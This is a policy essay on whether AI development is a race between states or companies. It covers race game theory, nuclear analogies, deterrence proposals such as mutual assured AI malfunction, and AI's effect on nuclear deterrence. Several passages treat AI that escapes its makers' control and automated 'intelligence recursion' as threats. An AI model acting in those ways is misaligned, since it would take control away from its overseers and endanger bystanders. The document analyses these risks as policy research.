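American politicians now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) much as they talked about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, recounts President Putin's 2017 statement that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's goal of leading the field by 2030. NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, reported growing fears of a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

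In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race as a danger separate from any actual race. People who believe they are racing may cut corners on safety or drift towards conflict, even if nobody is competing with them. The researchers accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talent and governments were announcing ambitious plans. They wanted to find ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

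Official U.S. language, by contrast, presented AI as a race to be won. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. President Trump claimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

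Opponents of regulation have used the phrase "AI race" to support their case. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use such language to persuade the public to accept risks to privacy and security now in return for a lead that would let the United States set the rules later.

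In 2026 some people inside the industry began to discuss controlling the pace of AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause. The usual objection to slowing down is that it would give China the lead. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. In early November President Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails, provided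 they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

### Is it a race?

The Manhattan Project had a finish line, because the test explosion of July 1945 left no doubt that the bomb worked. AGI has no agreed equivalent of that test. Many experts expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. If those few are right, the first developer to reach it has gained little advantage from doing so.

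*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that people who believe in a finish line usually mean a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its owner take control of everybody else. The belief depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose one state is three months ahead of another, and AI of a certain level makes research ten times faster. The leader reaches that level first and makes 30 months' progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival gets there. Its lead in capability has grown tenfold, although it is still only three months ahead in time.

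The leader would then have to turn its better AI into usable power before the rival caught up. Sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. James Fearon, whose model of arms races appeared earlier, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Others think spying would soon erase any lead. AI already does much of the engineering behind new AI, so faster research is more plausible than a sudden and lasting military advantage.

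It is also unclear who is competing in the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who stand to profit from it. According to the passage, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

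This matters for policy because one government can slow down all the companies in its territory at once. Suppose the best American company is a month ahead of the next American one and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. A law that delays every American company by three months leaves their order unchanged and the leader still three months ahead of China. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would not use up such a lead, but a second or third wait would, unless the Chinese companies slowed down too. The objection about China is therefore stronger against repeated delays than against a single one.

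Richardson's equations describe two sides that respond to each other's arms. American policy certainly responds to what Americans expect of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes journalists who wrote that every private conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". There is less evidence that China is responding in the same way. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though the United States could provoke it into doing so. China's 2030 goal doesn't show whether it is racing, because a country can want the world's leading AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first. During the missile gap, too, Washington responded to a rival programme that it expected but that did not appear.

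The race metaphor also implies a prize. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies used across the whole economy, rather than to a nuclear device or a battleship. Unlike extra warheads, which only threaten other countries, a rival's better factories also make goods that those countries can buy. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, in different algorithms and among different countries and armed groups, with no clear line between civilian and military work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, though competition in its military uses may become one. This distinction would be much less useful if a single system could improve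 factories and design weapons equally well.

There is still a good case for the word "race". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses it for a collective action problem in which nations and companies feel that they must build and deploy AI quickly to protect their positions. Haste may serve each one's short-term interests, but together they make everyone less safe, as in the nuclear arms race. The word "competition" would not convey this danger, because competition between bakers, for example, is usually good for their customers. The people involved also explain their behaviour by saying that they are in a race, so any account of that behaviour has to include this belief.

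Critics object that the word "race" makes speed sound like the whole point. Chatham House (2023), a London research institute, listed the idea of a race among states as one of four core assumptions of AI policy that should be questioned. CNAS argued in *Killer Apps* that falling behind was less dangerous to each country than deploying unsafe systems in the rush to keep up. A runner who falls usually hurts no one else, whereas an AI that escaped its makers' control could harm competitors and bystanders. Rendall and colleagues add two older dangers, that the United States might race and lose, and that fear of a shift in power might start a war.

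The word "race" fits AI companies better than states, since the companies watch one another's releases and hurry to match them. Anyone who applies it to states should say what the finish line is and give evidence that the other side is racing.

### A race with a precipice

Four years before Putin's remark, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the metaphor into a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

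A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But it also loses x in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when es/μ = 1/n, so in equilibrium

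s = μ/(ne),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful. So does a small μ, which means that teams differ little in skill and that cutting corners can easily decide the race.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the equilibrium becomes

s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e).

Weak teams now take few precautions, because caution doesn't help a team that loses, and stronger teams have to reduce their own precautions to stay ahead of them.

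If everybody knows everything, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let d be the leader's advantage in capability. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to s − d, but letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, and it prefers this as long as s is no more than d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, again with a maximum of 1. When the leader's advantage is small and enmity is high, it takes hardly any precautions.

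These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and range of skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that information increases the danger. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and the algebra shows that this holds in general. Learning about rivals as well as oneself usually increases the danger further, but in the last row it reduces the danger because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be more careful.

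In the model, the teams learn about one another's capabilities but have no way to make an agreement. Inspectors who could check precautions would let rivals promise to keep their level of precaution, s, high. The model leaves out this possibility, so it is not an argument against inspections like those under START.

The model makes Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry precise. For an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, e is close to 1. If talk of a race persuades more people to think so, the model predicts less caution, even though nobody's technology has changed. The model also assumes a single prize and a single race, so it applies only if there is a finish line.

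### What later models changed

Eoghan Stafford and colleagues published a more elaborate model in 2022. According to Hatz, it combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, such as uncertainty about the outcome and an advantage for whoever moves first. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in this model too. Investment in safety can also increase the overall risk, because states are tempted to deploy safer technology earlier.

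An invented example shows how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. A state values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. It can deploy its AI now, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster, or wait until the risk has fallen to 5 per cent, when either state is equally likely to deploy first. A safe success is then worth 0.75 on average, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. Deploying now is worth only 0.6, so the state waits. Then researchers find a way to halve both risks. Deploying now is worth 0.8 and waiting about 0.73, so the state deploys, and the risk of disaster rises from 5 per cent to 20. An improvement large enough to reduce the immediate risk below 5 per cent would have made everyone safer.

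*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether the AI race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It describes rival states as facing a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer mutual restraint to any kind of race. This is the prisoner's dilemma with the two highest payoffs exchanged, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer the first. If the payoffs are ranked from 1 to 4 and the ranks are treated as quantities, a state should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Leaders who keep announcing that a race is unavoidable push the other side's estimate below 50 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but that no such certainty exists and that deterrence and co-operation can affect what the opponent does.

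*The Manhattan Trap* defends these payoffs by arguing that whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, other great powers have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It would bring that advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. And if they kept control, they would have enough power to destroy the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

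This is a strong reply to people who want to race because they think the winner takes everything. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a useful but limited advantage, since that person expects both the gains and the dangers to be smaller. Someone who still favors racing can also answer that if China is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint prevents none of these dangers. The disagreement then depends on how likely China is to hold back, which has to be judged from evidence about China rather than from a payoff table.

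People playing governments sometimes make moves that the simpler models don't allow. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of AI. Its facilitators often saw a state that was behind start a conflict near the end of a game to stop its rival from dominating the world, which undid careful safety work. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility, since the losers simply lose. Players acting as China tended to prioritize safety, and those acting as companies were generally the most irresponsible. The exercise helps show what people under pressure think of doing, but a player's idea of the Chinese government is poor evidence of how the real government would act.

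### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

The race is one of many ideas that writers on AI have borrowed from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain. She added others from their reference lists and sorted the resulting 43 works by the problem they dealt with.

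| Problem | Nuclear precedent | A lesson that writers have drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | Secrecy before 1945 and plans for international control after it | Secrecy buys little time |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms-control treaties | Computer chips may be easier to monitor than software |
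| Safety regulation at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

The philosopher Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to criticise the idea that developers can leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for that work. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, this would mean a small d.

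Other works in the review examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that nations hand control of atomic energy to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One RAND analysis concludes that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

Many critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. AI is mostly software, private companies build it, it is used across the economy, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts and theories, such as deterrence, which the MAIM proposal adapts to AI. It can show why some ideas, such as an "IAEA for AI", would fail. It can also make ambitious ideas respectable, because serious people once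 proposed international control of atomic energy.

The second of these is the most persuasive. It uses what Hesse calls the negative analogy, the properties that the two cases do not share. An inspector can measure and guard uranium, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it. This difference leads researchers to ask what in AI is more like uranium, and several have settled on advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The borrowed concepts need more care because they bring assumptions with them. A writer who borrows "stability" from nuclear strategy also assumes two states with forces that each can count, while AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is not easy to count.

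Hatz's selection criteria also favour the analogy. She excluded works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations about AI. Critics who think nuclear history offers no lessons for AI are unlikely to have written papers that met these criteria. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but it doesn't test whether their conclusions are correct.

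### Critics and defenders in 2026

Gibbons writes that the nuclear comparison has won out over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She thinks it is misdirecting policy, but finds it helpful in showing how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can decide to release an AI model that may eventually harm millions of people. But missiles kill within about half an hour of an order, whereas any harm from a released model comes later, through the people who misuse it.

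That difference strengthens her case for giving the government time to deal with the threats. A president who believes that missiles are on the way has minutes to decide, so requiring a second person's consent could leave no time to respond. A company can test a model for months before releasing it, and requiring outside approval would only delay the release.

In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eighty years of nuclear governance can teach about non-proliferation, non-use and verification. They argue that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is sensible advice if the race is mainly between American companies, because American law can regulate all of them.

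In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, meaning the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. These effects would spread far beyond the target and could starve the attacker's own population.

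The comparison has defenders as well. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, looks to Cold War thinking for lessons about the AI threat. Chakravorti (2026) thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than electrification. He points to systemic risks, a need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship and weak institutions. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is more guarded. It notes that experts and officials regularly look to the atomic age, from the Manhattan Project to deterrence theory, for lessons about superintelligence, but it initially leaves open how appropriate and useful the comparison is.

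NonZero Newsletter defends a single idea from nuclear strategy, that rivals can both lose. A terrorist group might obtain self-replicating AI hackers that could wreck infrastructure in both rival countries, or one government might mistake a computer failure for an attack and retaliate. The argument requires only that a shared disaster be possible, as the newsletter says it is with pandemics, so it hardly depends on AI resembling a bomb.

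Calling for a new Manhattan Project requires a much closer resemblance. The analogy has at least two of the six uses that Khong attributed to analogies, because it suggests a course of action and makes that course seem likely to succeed. The original project had one customer, a narrow goal and a government that controlled the work, and American AI development has none of these. The Manhattan Project also began as a race against Germany, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.

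## Deterrence and stability models applied to advanced AI

The Allies tried to disrupt Germany's nuclear program while racing to build the atomic bomb first. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork that made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. The plant was running again within months, and American bombers attacked it that November. Some strategists now expect governments to treat a rival's most advanced AI projects in much the same way, and hope to turn that expectation into a system of deterrence.

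### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the training-data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

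Their case rests on a dilemma. If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Suppose that a rival puts the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence at 100 and the harm from one that its enemy controls at 60. If q is the probability that the enemy loses control, the expected harm is

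100q + 60(1 − q),

which is never less than 60. People who disagree about whether superintelligence would obey its makers can therefore both accept the argument. It does depend on the second figure. If an enemy's controlled superintelligence would do only 5 units of harm, because it brought a useful lead and no more, then careful safety work would remove most of the reason for sabotage.

Possible interference ranges from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical damage to data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, why they think AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. A state that tried to fix these weaknesses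 in the near future would fall behind in the race.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on how to make that behaviour less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a ladder of increasingly severe interference, tell one another which activities would provoke it, and let inspectors distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, and not protecting them so heavily that rivals see preparations for a bid for dominance. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

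### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja use the parallel mainly to explain the idea. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Cities and the people in them | An AI project and its hardware |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has superintelligence |
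| Evidence | Nuclear explosions, or warnings from radar and satellites | Estimates of how far a research programme has got |
| Time needed for repairs | Generations, if repair is possible | Hours to years |
| Purpose of carrying out the threat | Punishment | Prevention |

Engineers might restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy within hours, while replacing a chip factory could take years. The difference from nuclear retaliation affects how likely sabotage must be to succeed if it is to deter anybody. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in 2025 that giving up a project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose that a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage works with probability p, trying is worth

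100(1 − p) − 10,

and the state will carry on unless p is above 90 per cent. A nuclear threat can deter with a chance of one in a hundred, because the loss would be so much greater than the gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection, might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. Its rivals could then take harsher steps. If sabotage brought the state a further loss of 20, it would give up once p passed 75 per cent. But that further loss is a punishment, so the rivals would again have to convince the state that they were willing to inflict it.

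Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, the two critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja discuss most, doubted that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim would know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is true, but they also want early, mild interference to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and the warning will fail if engineers mistake a spoiled training run for a software fault.

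In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes to keep order. Hendrycks and colleagues could point to the ABM Treaty, under which the two governments left most of their cities undefended so that neither would dare to start a war. MAIM asks them to leave their data centres exposed for a similar reason. Unlike a city, however, a data centre close to producing superintelligence is a potential weapon as well as a hostage, so an exposed one also resembles a bomber on a known airfield, which an enemy has reason to strike first.

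One formal argument suggests why something like MAIM might be needed. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 10 and π is 0.9, this threshold is about 122 when D is 1,000, and about 1,122 when D is 10,000. A worse disaster makes an attack less attractive. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, D has no effect on the threshold, because a state that waits is just as likely to suffer a disaster that somebody else causes. MAIM would give a state a reason to wait, since it could stop its rival instead of having to finish first. The model's gloomy result assumes, however, that one state's restraint has no effect on what the other does.

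### Can rivals see the line?

MAIM requires governments to know when a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold examines this requirement in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The US government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a bid. It might also miss a new kind of model that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

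Suppose a rival runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. If an intelligence service has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real bid and a 10 per cent chance of mistaking each harmless project for one, it will raise an average of 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. If it demands stronger evidence, and the chances fall to 50 per cent and 1 per cent, most alarms will be correct, but it will miss the real bid half the time. The radar operators in Schelling's example faced the same trade-off between missing bombers and firing at seagulls.

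It is also unclear what the spies should look for. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish intelligence recursion from research in which people use AI. That boundary was easier to imagine in early 2025 than now. In the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, technologists warned that companies "could be close to automating AI research" (Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026). If AI systems propose, run and interpret every experiment, and a manager approves a list of them once a week, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether this counts as intelligence recursion.

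*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the AI policy research institute IAPS, raises the deeper difficulty that no single threshold brings supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between states' capabilities. If the United States and China both automated AI research and kept level, they would both have crossed MAIM's line, but neither could dominate the other. A state that pulled far ahead by older methods could become dominant without crossing it.

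Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that a government can leave its response vague, though we do not know whether any rival wanted to attack the grid. It is less helpful when the uncertainty is about whether the forbidden act has taken place, because a change in how a company does research is less obvious than a national blackout.

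The time available for checking may make up for some of this. Governments have only minutes to judge a missile warning, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Inspectors could visit and diplomats could ask questions if the longer estimate is right, but the shorter one would require a working inspection system beforehand, and Arnold notes that some of the AI tools such a system would depend on do not exist yet.

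### Exposed and protected projects

Intelligence agencies have to recognise a bid while sabotage can still succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project is a real bid, and that it will know for certain in a year. It puts its loss from a successful bid at 100 and its loss from carrying out sabotage, including the risk of war, at 20. The table gives its expected losses.

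| Chance that sabotage works | Sabotage now | Wait, and sabotage only a real bid | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% now and in a year | 26 | 12 | 30 |
| 80% now, 30% in a year | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| 10% now and in a year | 47 | 33 | 30 |

In the first row, the rival leaves its project exposed, so the government can wait for better evidence. In the second, the rival is moving its project out of reach, so the government does best to attack at once, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. This is the reason for MAIM's odd advice against protecting data centres.

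The third row supports the opposite advice. If the project is already well protected, sabotage is not worth attempting. Mazarr recommends "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make their AI industries and societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also base their approach on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

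Both policies remove the reason for an early attack, and the most dangerous period is the move from one to the other. Their outcomes differ if the bid is real. In the third row, the government does nothing and accepts a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. Mazarr can accept this risk because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no state gains complete dominance at a single moment. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to let one state leap ahead, so they would find the same risk intolerable.

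Spreading a project over several sites protects it less well than it protects a nuclear force. If sabotage disables each site with an independent probability of 80 per cent, a project at one site has a 20 per cent chance of escaping. If the same computers are divided among five sites, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one site survives, but almost no chance that all of them do. A few surviving missiles are enough to retaliate, but a project that has lost four-fifths of its computers has lost most of its speed. Dispersal therefore makes a project less likely to be stopped but more likely to be delayed. It offers better protection once training is finished, because one surviving copy of the model may be enough.

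Arnold also describes a spiral of fear, in which each side reasons that it will be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. Schelling's householder and burglar reason in nearly the same way, but here going first protects a state very little. Wrecking a rival's data centre, unlike destroying its bombers on an airfield, does not stop its agents and hackers from striking back at the attacker's data centres. The spiral becomes a serious danger if AI systems themselves do the hacking, because wrecking the data centre would then destroy the rival's means of attack.

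Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other in near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence would create these fears with or without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work. The "mutual" in MAIM fits Russia poorly, since a state with no leading AI project has nothing comparable to lose.

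Their answer also assumes that governments already think this way. Mazarr finds that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories and keep them running. Announcing a doctrine of sabotage could create some of the fear it is meant to manage. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive American response.

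### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation, and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures", would bring most of the benefits expected from a race at much lower risk. People who favour racing often picture the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, a state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races, so racing is better whatever the rival does.

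Sabotage can change this game. Suppose a state that holds back can wreck a lone racer's project half the time, leaving the racer with 0 and itself with 3. If we treat the payoffs as quantities, racing alone is now worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Holding back while the rival races is worth 1.5 on average, still less than the 2 from racing too. The game is now a trust dilemma, so mutual restraint can last.

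In this example, mutual restraint is better than racing alone when the chance of successful sabotage is above 25 per cent. The threshold was 90 per cent in the earlier example because a state that gave up its project got nothing in return. A weak threat can therefore deter a state that also gains from restraint, which is a good reason to combine deterrence with cooperation. But the paper also lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, citing Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, so deterrence is safer than a race only if governments rarely have to carry out their threats.

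States may often have to carry out preventive attacks on rivals' AI projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest game both choose sabotage. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. Preventive attacks could also grow out of an existing dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry for ordinary military reasons.

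The confusion over what "stability" means has carried over from nuclear strategy to writing on AI. The editors of the collection that includes Mueller's chapter did not ask contributors to use a common definition. Sarah Kreps argues there that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states cannot judge one another's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is destabilising, because companies and governments take fewer precautions when they hurry. They can both be right, since a shorter race reduces the time in which states might misjudge a rival but also the time available to make the technology safe.

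The distinction between crisis stability and arms-race stability would also be useful for AI. AI development would have crisis stability if no government had a strong incentive to sabotage or attack early, and arms-race stability if none had a strong incentive to speed up. Well-protected data centres could make sabotage pointless without slowing the race. A believable threat of sabotage might slow the race but tempt one side to carry it out too soon.

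### Could AI expose nuclear forces?

Much of the case for MAIM depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that the sole owner of a superintelligence might destroy its rivals without retaliation. If superintelligence could not defeat deterrence, the loser of an AI race would be poorer and weaker but would still have its nuclear deterrent.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani considered three ways a country could escape nuclear retaliation: finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling the networks that carry its orders, and stopping its missiles in flight. They think AI will help with each but probably won't make any of them reliable enough to act on.

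Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, sound becomes distorted as it travels, and submarines are getting quieter while the ocean gets noisier. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But covering even part of the ocean would take enormous numbers of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters the defender controls. The defender could jam this equipment or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

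Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has displayed its launchers in parades, so engineers have pictures to train an AI recognition system on. An attacker that could narrow down a launcher's position would need fewer warheads to destroy it. But here too the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, building decoys, moving the trucks at night or under cloud, and driving them faster.

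Finding most of an enemy's nuclear weapons would not be enough to disarm it. If AI gave an attacker an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines and 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, the attacker would have only a 22 per cent chance of finding them all. The chances would not be independent if a breakthrough exposed every submarine at once. But the attacker could not test the breakthrough against the whole enemy force, and a president would have to decide whether to trust it.

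Missile defence must track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals would hide the data needed to train it or plant misleading data during their missile tests. According to Winter-Levy, Americans were discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a harbour.

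Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. Such attacks might delay an order to retaliate while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. But the networks are among the best protected that any state has, and an attacker cannot rehearse on the real ones without seeming to start a war. Britain also gives its submarine commanders sealed letters from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed.

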